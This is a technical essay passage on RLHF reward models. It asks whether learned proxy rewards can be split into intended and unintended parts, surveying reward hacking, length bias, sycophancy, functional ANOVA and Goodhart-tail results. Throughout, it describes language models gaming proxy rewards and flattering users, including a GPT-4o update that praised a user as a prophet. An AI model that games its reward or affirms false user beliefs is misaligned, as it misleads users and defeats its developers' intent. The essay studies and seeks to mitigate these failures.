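# Whether Learned Objectives Can Be Split into Intended and Unintended Parts

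## What is learned, and what it means to split it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it because most people can say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They collect many such choices, train a second network to predict them, and use that network's scores to train the language model. The scores only approximate what the developers want, and a model in training can reach high scores in ways they did not want, which is called reward hacking. A common response is to look for the faulty part of the score and subtract it. This assumes that training produced a sum of a wanted part and an unwanted part, which is not obviously true.

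### From comparisons to a score

A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on sample answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which is a language model with its output layer changed to give a single number for a prompt and response.

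The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links that number to the choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $r$ is the score. If the first response scores one point higher than the second, a person has a 73% chance of picking it, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The score therefore has no natural zero, and OpenAI's team set one by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

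In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Pushed too far, this yields repeated text, sudden switches of language, or readable mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers, to take examples from Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

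$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the output probabilities of the model in training, $\pi$, have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert. In the ideal case the problem has an exact solution:

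$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponential makes small scoring errors expensive. With $\beta = 0.1$, one undeserved point multiplies a response's odds against its rivals by about 22,000.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare the true reward, which measures exactly what the designers intend, with the proxy reward, which is used in training. The pair is hackable if some change in the model's behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores one and cleaning the other two rooms scores zero, but the owner would score them one and two. If the proxy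 counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable. However, Skalse and colleagues proved that when all randomised behaviour is allowed, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all behaviour identically or one of them is constant.

That test is very strict, since a single reversal anywhere is enough for a proxy to fail. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base model, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy results in a lower true reward than the base model achieves.

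### Length and agreement

Two features of responses recur in this research, and length is the simpler one. Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, and models trained on them write longer answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues (2023) that a reward based only on length reproduces most of the improvement that RLHF obtained from existing reward models. Length is easy to measure, but it also carries some information about quality, because a thorough answer often needs to be longer.

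The other feature is agreement with the user. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that, as Lambert recounts, it praised a user who reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet". Researchers use the term sycophancy for affirming a user's stated or implied position even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a score $A(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, for how strongly a response endorses the position in the prompt, whether or not that position is true. It defines a model's sycophancy as its average $A$ over prompts whose position is false.

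Separating agreement from truth in this way is useful because agreement is not itself a fault. When the user is right, a correct answer agrees with them. A reward model that ignored agreement would fail to reward "yes, that is correct" in those cases, so agreement can belong to the intended part on one prompt and the unintended part on another.

### Two kinds of learned objective

"Learned objective" can mean the reward model's scoring function or the goals of the language model trained on those scores. Anyone with the reward model can test the scoring function directly by giving it a response and reading the score. The language model outputs only text, so an observer has to infer its goals, if it has any, from its behaviour or its internals.

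*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws this distinction between what a system is optimised for and what it optimises for. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't optimise for anything. The paper's example of a system that does is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for either. The reward was not flawed, so it has no unintended part to remove. Ward, Everitt and colleagues reserve "reward hacking" for cases where the objective itself is misspecified, and call failures like heading for the red objects "misgeneralisation".

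Agreement with the user shows why the difference matters in practice. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models from five families, including versions from before and after the later stages of training. They put multiple-choice questions to each model with and without an added claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model, trained only to predict text, already deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to a speaker described as usually wrong. The tendency to drop an answer merely because the user objected was largely absent from the base models but present in every model with further training.

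What people call sycophancy is at least two behaviours, and one of them is present before any reward model is used. Taking an agreement bonus out of the reward removes an incentive to agree, but it does not by itself remove a habit the model already had. A reward that penalised false agreement might train that habit away.

### The assumption and its three readings

The assumption behind the subtraction fits on one line:

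$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{intended part} + \text{unintended part}$$

Its appeal comes from the exact solution above, where a sum in the exponent becomes a product with one factor for each part. Subtracting the unintended part and training again from the same starting model gives exactly the model that the true reward would have produced.

Published methods do write rewards this way. Huang and colleagues take the score of a response to be a calibrated reward plus a bias that depends only on one measurable characteristic, in their main case the number of characters:

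$$r_\theta(x) = r^*_\theta(x) + b\big(c(x)\big)$$

where $x$ now stands for prompt and response together and $c(x)$ is the length. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, begin from the trained language model instead. They infer a reward that would explain how its responses differ from those it gave before RLHF, break that reward into a list of feature contributions, and sort the list into a "clean" sum and a "hack" sum. They describe the repairs that follow as surgical. The assumption is thus in use for both kinds of learned objective, though the equation can mean three quite different things.

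On the arithmetic reading, the unintended part is whatever remains after subtracting the true reward from the proxy. This remainder always exists because both are numbers, but its existence implies nothing about its form. For the robot whose proxy rewards only the attic, the remainder is minus one point for the bedroom and minus one for the kitchen. The proxy's fault is that it omits those rooms, so there is no piece of it to cut out. Or suppose that a reward model scores agreement two points too high when the user is wrong and correctly when the user is right. The remainder is again definite, but subtracting it requires knowing, for each response, whether the user is right, and anyone who knew that for every response would have little need of the reward model.

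The statistical reading adds a condition: across some collection of responses, the two parts vary independently. Huang and colleagues need a version of this, which they state openly. Given the lengths of two responses, the expected difference in their true quality must be zero, whatever the lengths are:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r^*_\theta(x_1) - r^*_\theta(x_2) \;\big|\; c(x_1), c(x_2) \,\big] = 0$$

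If that holds, any gap in average score between long and short responses must come from the bias, and averaging can estimate it. But if longer answers in the collection really are better on average, the estimate also includes that difference in quality, and correcting for the bias removes both.

The independence also depends on the particular collection of responses. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analyse corrections that fit a reward model's reliance on a feature and subtract the fitted amount. They call this associational because it removes the reliance measured on one set of responses, not the feature's causal contribution to the score. The fitted coefficient depends on both the responses and the reward model, so it generally changes when measured on other responses.

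On the mechanistic reading, the two parts are separate components of the network, and disabling the unintended one leaves the intended one's output unchanged for every response, including untested ones. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to build a reward model with this property. Their network divides its internal representation of a response in two and computes the score from only one half, while another training signal pushes information about the reward out of the other half. They intend the unused half for attributes they class as irrelevant to the reward, such as length and sycophantic bias. However, agreement as such would be relevant whenever the user is right.

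The statistical and mechanistic readings can each hold without the other. A network might contain a self-contained length counter whose output correlates with quality because the long answers in the data tend to be better. The two parts would then be mechanistically separate but statistically dependent. Or length and quality might be uncorrelated in the data but carried by the same internal units, so that disabling one would damage the other. Evidence for one reading therefore does not establish the other. Beigi and colleagues label a feature as "hack" when its contribution on known hacked responses lies more than two standard deviations above its usual level. This criterion is statistical, but the surgical repair requires the parts to be mechanistically separate.

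Only the mechanistic reading justifies targeted correction, an intervention that removes one unwanted part of a learned objective and leaves the rest unchanged. Subtracting a term on paper, or finding no correlation in a sample, cannot show that the rest will stay unchanged when someone alters the system. A statistical correction may still be worth making, since it can improve scores on average over responses like the sampled ones. But the next step in RLHF is to train a model to produce high-scoring responses, and there is no reason to expect those responses to resemble the sample.

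### Intended by whom

All three readings take the intended part as given, but in real projects it is less settled than the notation implies. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what each user wanted, and acknowledge that a contractor reading only the prompt may infer wrongly. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. They were also told to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, and the team describes the latter priorities as what it really cared about. The unintended remainder of the same reward model therefore depends on which instructions define the intent. For example, a high score for a response that helps a user with something harmful is intended under the training instructions but an error under the evaluation instructions.

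In other cases, the designers may have no view. Shapira and colleagues' informal account of sycophancy includes echoing a user's ideology on contestable questions, but their formal measure covers only false positions, which excludes contestable opinions. Until someone decides whether an assistant should affirm such an opinion, argue with it or stay neutral, the true reward is undefined on those prompts and can't be subtracted from the proxy to find the unintended part.

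## When an additive split exists and when there is only one

Even if the designers have decided that they want correct answers and that length should not matter, the learned score may not be the sum of a correctness part and a length part. With two features, four scores are enough to check whether it is.

### A test with four scores

Take two yes/no features of a response, whether it is right and whether it is long. Write $r_{ij}$ for the score, with $i=1$ for a right answer and $j=1$ for a long one. An additive score is a constant, plus a fixed amount for being right, plus a fixed amount for being long. Length must then be worth the same on right answers ($r_{11}-r_{10}$) as on wrong ones ($r_{01}-r_{00}$), which means that

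$$r_{11} - r_{10} - r_{01} + r_{00} = 0$$

The condition is also sufficient, since $r_{00}$, $r_{10}-r_{00}$ and $r_{01}-r_{00}$ then serve as the constant and the two amounts. If the left side comes to anything other than zero, the features interact, so what one of them is worth depends on the other. Here is an invented reward model that fails the test:

| | Short | Long | Worth of length |
|---|---|---|---|
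| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The left side is 2.2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −0.8. Labellers could produce scores like these if they fall back on length when they can't tell whether an answer is right.

A developer who wants to subtract a single number for length would naturally subtract the average amount that length adds to the score. That average is 0.6 if half the answers are right and 0.28 if nine in ten are. Subtracting 0.6 from every long answer lowers the wrong ones to 0.4 and the right ones to 1.6. A wrong answer still gains 0.4 by being long, while a right answer now loses 0.4. In Bradley-Terry terms, the correction lowers the probability that the longer of two wrong answers is preferred from 73% to 60%. For two right answers, that probability falls from 55% to 40%.

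The first error is an undercorrection and the second is an overcorrection. A better estimate of the average would not remove them, because the remaining length effects on wrong and right answers will differ by 0.8 whatever number the developer subtracts.

Additivity is a stricter condition when there are more features. Ten yes/no features define 1,024 kinds of response, and an additive score has to reproduce all their scores from 11 numbers.

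### Main effects depend on the sample

Statisticians can write any score as a sum if they allow terms for interactions. The method is functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, which Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, write as

$$f(X) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots$$

The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the average score, each $f_i$ is the main effect of one feature, and the later terms are interactions among two or more features.

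The formula needs a rule for what counts as a main effect, because we can move amounts between its terms without changing any score. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that this leads to contradictory descriptions of the same model. The length table has the same problem. One description starts from a short wrong answer and adds 2 for being right and 1 for being long, then subtracts 0.8 if the answer is both. Another starts from a long right answer at 2.2 and subtracts 1.2 for being wrong, 0.2 for being short, and a further 0.8 for being both. Length is worth 1 in the first description and 0.2 in the second, yet both give the same four scores.

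Functional ANOVA picks one split by leaving as little as possible in the interactions. Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm moves the average of each row and column from the interaction table into the main effects, and repeats this until those averages are zero. The averages are weighted by how common each kind of response is, so the result depends on those frequencies. With all four kinds equally common, the average score is 1.3, correctness adds or subtracts 0.8, length adds or subtracts 0.3, and the interaction adds or subtracts 0.2. The gap between long and short responses is again 0.6.

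The variances of these terms are 0.64, 0.09 and 0.04, so the interaction is only 5% of the total. Ferrere and colleagues found that main effects and pairwise interactions often capture most of the variance in the models they tested. This helps describe a model, but it doesn't make the main effects safe to subtract. In the length table, an interaction with 5% of the variance makes the length correction wrong by 0.4 in both directions.

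In the examples so far, right answers have been no longer than wrong ones. When features are correlated, simple averages give the wrong split even for a score with no interaction. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) works through the function $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, where the two inputs have mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$. Averaging gives $x_2$ a main effect of $(\beta_2 + \beta_1\rho)x_2$ and produces an interaction, $-\beta_2\rho x_1 - \beta_1\rho x_2$, that the function does not contain. Let $x_1$ be quality and $x_2$ length, with $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\rho = 0.5$. This score ignores length, yet length receives a main effect of $0.5x_2$, which the false interaction cancels. A developer who subtracted that main effect would introduce a length penalty.

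The generalised version of functional ANOVA avoids this. It requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features. For features with a limited number of values, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, derive an explicit formula. Applied to two yes/no features, it makes the size of the interaction in each cell of the table inversely proportional to $p_{ij}$, the share of responses in that cell. The main effect of length in the example is then

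$$1 - 0.8 \cdot \frac{1/p_{00} + 1/p_{01}}{1/p_{00} + 1/p_{01} + 1/p_{10} + 1/p_{11}}$$

Suppose half the answers are right, as before, but nine in ten of the right answers are long, compared with half of the wrong ones. The reward model is the same, but the main effect of length is now 0.79 instead of 0.6 because there are few short right answers to compare with the long ones. The plain gap in average score between long and short answers is 1.44, since long answers are also more often right.

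Ferrere and colleagues prove that the split is unique when every combination of feature values has some chance of appearing. If some combination never occurs, more than one split is possible. Without the short right answers in the example, the remaining scores of 0, 1 and 2.2 are exactly additive, with 1 for length and 1.2 for correctness. That sum predicts 1.2 for a short right answer, which the reward model would score at 2. In such cases Ferrere and colleagues favour the simplest split, with mostly low-order terms. This is a sensible convention for explaining a model, but the analyst has then chosen additivity.

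### Variance and causes

Geneticists had a similar argument in the 1970s. Some researchers treated heritability, the share of variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences, as a guide to how much changing the environment could alter the trait. Richard Lewontin replied in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) that dividing up variance is different from dividing up causes. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count the bricks each has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't sensibly measure who did more.

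Analysis of variance measures differences from the average, but this does not avoid the problem. The variance it assigns to the environment depends on which genotypes are in the population, and the variance it assigns to genes depends on which environments are present. Lewontin therefore called the apparent separation of causes "a pure illusion". Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. In the length table, the variance is 0.77 when all four kinds of response are equally common. If every answer is short, the scores are 0 and 2, and the variance rises to 1 even though length no longer varies.

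Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, which lists the trait that results from each combination of genotype and environment. In data on fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, the survival curves of many genotypes crossed, so the genotype that survived best depended on the temperature. He made one exception for cases where genetic and environmental effects add, because the differences between genotypes are then the same in every environment and the make-up of the population no longer matters.

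He also warned against inferring additivity from a small measured interaction, because a population living in a narrow range of environments usually shows much less interaction than exists over the whole range. The warning applies to reward models too, because a trained language model's responses may not resemble the sample used to measure the interaction.

Anyone with access to a reward model can fill in the table directly by scoring a short and a long version of the same answer, whereas human geneticists cannot raise the same person in several environments. The main difficulty is writing two versions that differ only in length.

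Even with a table of scores, a developer must still choose which average to subtract. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, considers which distribution of genotypes and environments should count as standard: a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced. A developer could likewise average over the responses in the training comparisons, those in a test set, or those the language model will write after training. These choices can give different length effects, and the reward model's scores provide no reason to prefer one.

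### Which preferences add up

Economists have studied which preferences an additive score can represent. Their central condition is preferential independence. A group of features is preferentially independent of the rest if people rank the group's possible values in the same order whatever fixed values the other features have. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved that an additive score can represent the preferences if at least three features matter, every group of features is preferentially independent of the others, the preferences are continuous, and each feature varies without gaps.

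Yes/no features such as correctness violate the assumption about gaps. The theory also becomes more complicated when few features vary finely enough to offset changes in the others. Christophe Gonzales gives an example in which only two features vary this finely. Preferential independence holds there, but the preferences need not satisfy the Thomsen condition, a consistency requirement on trade-offs that every additive score meets.

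A good judge prefers agreement with the user when the user is right and disagreement when the user is wrong. This reversal violates the independence condition, so no additive score in "agrees" and "user is right" can represent the judge's preferences, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change this.

The length table passes because long answers score higher than short ones, whether right or wrong, and right answers score higher than wrong ones at both lengths. Raising the top score from 2.2 to 3 makes the table additive without changing the ranking. A developer could therefore stretch the scale this way and then subtract 1 from the score of each long answer, leaving 0 for every wrong answer and 2 for every right one. But the stretch would apply to all responses that score above 2, whatever the reason for their score, and the developer would need the table to find the right stretch.

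RLHF uses the size of the rewards as well as their ranking, since a larger bonus raises a response's odds by more. An additive ranking is therefore a weaker condition than an additive score, and the equation that splits the proxy reward is about the score.

### What comparisons leave open

Up to this point the scores were known. In practice developers infer them from people's choices between responses to the same prompt. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences, these choices leave open a shift $c(x)$ for each prompt. Whether the user is right is a fact about the prompt, so its main effect can disappear into $c(x)$ and comparisons can't reveal it. Its interaction with agreement survives, because the shift cancels on each prompt:

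$$\big[r(\text{agree}) - r(\text{disagree})\big]_{\text{user right}} - \big[r(\text{agree}) - r(\text{disagree})\big]_{\text{user wrong}}$$

Comparisons can therefore show whether a reward for agreement depends on truth, if the data include both kinds of prompt and both kinds of response. Otherwise, many rewards fit the data equally well. For example, if labellers never saw a short right answer, their choices give no information about its score.

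A deeper ambiguity remains even when every score is known, because the learner is not given a list of features. A reward model receives text and has to form its own internal description of it during training. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved that unsupervised disentanglement, which means finding the separate factors behind data without labels, is impossible without further assumptions about the data and the model. For any set of two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many other sets with exactly the same distribution in which every new factor depends on every old one, so unlabelled data cannot be used to distinguish the original set from the others.

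Two independent bell-curve variables illustrate the theorem. Call them $z_1$ for correctness and $z_2$ for length, each with variance one, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new variables are also independent and normally distributed with variance one, but each mixes correctness with length. The reward $z_1 + 0.5z_2$ is about $1.06u + 0.35v$ in the new variables, which is also a sum of two independent parts. Deleting the $v$ term as the unwanted part would leave $0.75z_1 + 0.75z_2$, which rewards length more than the original did.

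Preference data come with labels, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to them directly. Labels identify the combination of factors that people's choices follow, but if those choices favour both correctness and length, the labels don't show where to divide the combination. Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour involves a related ambiguity, because different goals combined with different ways of planning can produce the same actions.

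### Assumptions that make the factors recoverable

Further information can distinguish between splits that otherwise fit equally well. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove two theorems showing that the factors they call non-spurious can be recovered as a whole block, up to an invertible transformation. A reward model trained on the block would have all the information in those factors, though the individual factors might still be mixed together.

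The first theorem covers a known shortcut with a measurable stand-in, such as the number of words. It assumes that the hidden factors and the text determine each other. Every factor that is statistically independent of the stand-in counts as non-spurious. The stand-in must affect the other factors strongly enough that the probability of any event involving them changes with its value. Two values, such as short and long, can be enough. The proof relies on the non-spurious block having the same distribution at both values, which would not be true if any spurious factor were mixed into the block.

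Real preference data are unlikely to fit this definition of non-spurious. If right answers tend to be longer, then correctness is not independent of length, so it falls among the theorem's spurious factors. The theorem recovers the part of a response that is unrelated to length, which is the intended part only if nothing the designers want is correlated with length.

The second theorem needs no stand-in and relies on differences between labellers. Its assumptions are stricter:

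- Each labeller's reward is a linear function of some subset of the hidden factors, plus independent noise.
- The distribution of a labeller's rewards is enough to determine its parameters.
- The factors vary in as many independent directions as there are factors, and so do the weights that labellers could give them.
- Among labellers who use the same factors, the weights do not all lie in some smaller space.
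- Every labeller uses all of the non-spurious factors.
- No spurious factor influences every labeller.

The theorem's linearity assumption rules out a reward for agreement that varies with whether the claim is true, unless "agrees with a true claim" is itself one of the hidden factors. The theorem also treats each labeller's reward as a noisy number, while preference data record choices between two options and often pool the labellers. Finally, it requires every labeller to use all the non-spurious factors, and this fails when some labellers cannot check a proof or a medical claim.

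The condition on shared shortcuts may be the hardest to meet. If all labellers favour longer answers, or answers that agree with them, the shortcut looks exactly like a value they share. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the last two conditions are both necessary. Recruiting more labellers helps only if some of them lack the bias.

The method partly worked in their experiments, which tested only the case with a known stand-in. On artificial data built to match the theory, the recovered and true factors predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. For sycophancy, the team added "Yes, you are right." to some responses so that the phrase was correlated with correct answers in training, then weakened that correlation in testing. The method's worst-case accuracy was 63%, against 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores.

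That is a clear gain, but 63% is still low for a choice between two responses. The training data also fit the theory poorly, because a phrase that goes with correct answers is not independent of correctness. The team added the phrase to good answers when the user's opinion was correct and to bad answers when it was incorrect. A judge would therefore be right to reward the phrase when the opinion was correct and penalise it when the opinion was incorrect. Treating the phrase as spurious ignores this useful interaction.

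### Building the split into training

Other researchers shape the reward model's training so that it learns the split they want. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome that does this with extra comparisons and doesn't require anyone to name the shortcuts in advance. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality for each question, then rewrites existing answers to improve or damage one attribute at a time. Pairing each rewrite with the original answer teaches the reward model to respond to that attribute. For other pairs, the method places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, because neither answer is relevant there and differences in style should not matter.

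On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, one version of Crome built on Google's Gemma-2-9B reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method. It also beat both on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording meant to preserve an answer's meaning. But the Bradley-Terry version of Crome did worse than the earlier method on the harder chat questions, scoring 65.8% against 69.2%.

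The mathematical case for Crome represents each attribute as +1 or −1 and assumes that the true reward has the form

$$R^* = \sum_i \theta_i C_i + \sum_{i \neq i'} \theta_{i,i'}\, C_i C_{i'}$$

Srivastava and colleagues call the attributes that should matter, $C_i$, causal. Pairs of them may interact. The learned reward may contain terms for spurious attributes and for their products with causal ones, but those terms are all zero in the true reward. Under further assumptions, the error in the recovered weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes.

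This allows more than a plain sum, but every attribute must be either causal or spurious. Agreeing with the user is good when the user is right, so agreement has to go on the causal list, as does any other feature that a correct judgement must use. The list can also change with the question. Srivastava and colleagues give formatting as an example of a spurious attribute, but in their worked example, where a user asks for a table, the language model lists format among the five attributes that should count.

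The proof also assumes that rewriting a causal attribute leaves the spurious ones unchanged. Under that assumption, correcting a short wrong answer in the length table raises its score by 2, and correcting a long one raises it by 1.2. If both corrections are equally valuable, training on these pairs would reveal the interaction. It could not reveal the main effect of length, because both answers in each pair have the same length. The proof makes such terms zero by choosing the smallest weights that fit the data.

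Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting an answer often changes spurious attributes too, and that separating these from the intended ones is very hard. The ties are meant to deal with this. But a tie between two irrelevant answers shows only that style should not affect the reward when an answer is irrelevant. The same holds for relevant answers only if the effects of style and relevance are additive. Srivastava and colleagues explain that bullet points should earn a reward only if the content is relevant, which describes an interaction between style and relevance.

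CausalRM, the model by Yang and colleagues, builds the split into the network by dividing a representation in two and computing the score from one half. During training, a second predictor learns to predict people's choices from the unused half, while the representation is adjusted to make that predictor fail. If length predicts those choices, this tends to remove information about length from the unused half. The two halves together must still reproduce the original representation, so that information would tend to move into the half that sets the score. A penalty on how much information the scoring half carries discourages this.

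Yang and colleagues support the design with experiments but do not prove that the intended factors can be recovered. In one test, they put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones. On test data where the phrase was equally common in both, CausalRM's average accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower than after training on clean data, while an ordinary reward model's was 11.4 points lower. So the design can reduce reliance on an unwanted cue that predicts the labels. But the phrase has no value on any prompt, whereas the value of agreement depends on the facts.

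*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) makes the score a sum of learned factors. Each factor's strength and weight must be zero or positive, and training favours solutions with few active factors. These restrictions exclude many of the rotations that make a split ambiguous, because rotating the axes usually makes some strengths negative. But ordinary reward models already end in a weighted sum of internal numbers, so having a sum does not make any term the intended part. A single factor could still respond to both correctness and length. And because no factor can lower the score, the model can penalise false agreement only by not adding a reward that another response receives.

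## Treating the proxy as true value plus error

Some theorists do not try to describe the unwanted part of a reward at all. They simply write

$$U = V + X$$

where $U$ is the proxy reward of a response, $V$ is its true value (the true reward) and $X$ is the error, defined as the difference between them. This is the arithmetic reading of the split, so it holds for any reward model. To predict what optimisation will do, we also need to know how common very large errors are and whether the errors are independent of true value.

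Most of this work concerns Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger (the tail of the error's distribution).

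### Heavy and light tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether the KL penalty in RLHF protects true value from errors in the proxy. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

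Suppose the proxy scores of the starting model's responses are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that some other model then has an average proxy score as high as we like and a KL divergence from the starting model as small as we like. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average score, and the KL divergence is about

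$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

Let $c = 10$ and let the original probability of exceeding $t$ be $1/t^3$. With a threshold of 1,000, the new model gives extreme responses 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.16 nats (natural-log units). With a threshold of one million, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the original probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats at both thresholds.

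A model this close to the starting model must also have nearly the same average true value, provided that true value is light-tailed. The proxy can therefore rise without limit while true value stays where it began, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because optimisation fails to raise true value but does not lower it.

This argument does not assume that error and true value are independent, but it shows only that such models exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing under an ordinary penalty, perhaps along with true value. They worry more about developers holding the KL divergence at a fixed level, because a model can then gain most by making its rare hacked responses more extreme and letting its other responses get worse.

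Their result for light tails is more encouraging. If error and true value are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit. The exact solution to the RLHF problem shows why. It multiplies the probability of each response by

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}$$

If the error is independent of true value, the error factor $e^{X/\beta}$ has the same average at every level of true value, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Training on the proxy then gives the same average true value as training on the true reward with the same $\beta$. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is infinite and the argument fails.

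The formal statement of this theorem does not mention independence, but Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion that the theorem requires it. Their two theorems about a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only responses scoring above a threshold, also require it. As the threshold rises, average true value returns to its original level if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if the error is light-tailed.

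### The same sum with dependent parts

An example with normal distributions shows how much depends on independence. Let $V$ and $X$ be jointly normal with mean zero, and let their standard deviations be 1 and 2. The expected true value of a response with proxy score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}\; u$$

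At correlation 0 the fraction is 1/5. At correlation −0.6 the covariance is −1.2 and the fraction is −0.2/2.6, or about −0.08. The table also gives the effect of RLHF with $\beta = 0.5$, computed from the exact solution.

| Correlation of $V$ and $X$ | Expected $V$ per point of $U$ | Change in average $U$ | Change in average $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | +10 | +2 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.08 | +5.2 | −0.4 |

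The proxy is true value plus light-tailed error in every row, but training on it raises true value in the first row and lowers it in the last. Halving $\beta$ would double all the changes, so at correlation −0.6, weakening the penalty lowers true value without limit. The light-tail theorem implies the opposite when the error is independent of true value. A negative correlation like this could arise if labellers overrated fluent wrong answers and underrated correct answers they could not follow.

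Proxy scores alone are not enough to detect the problem. When true value and error have a correlation of −0.6, the scores follow a normal distribution with variance 2.6. They would have the same distribution if true value and error were independent, with variances 1 and 1.6, but then expected true value would rise by 0.38 points for each additional point of proxy reward.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study optimisation by threshold without assuming that true value and error are independent. For jointly normal variables they derive the same fraction, and they conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. But they assume that true value varies more than the error, so the covariance cannot be negative enough to reverse the sign. In the example the error has four times the variance of true value, so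 the assumption fails and a reversal is possible.

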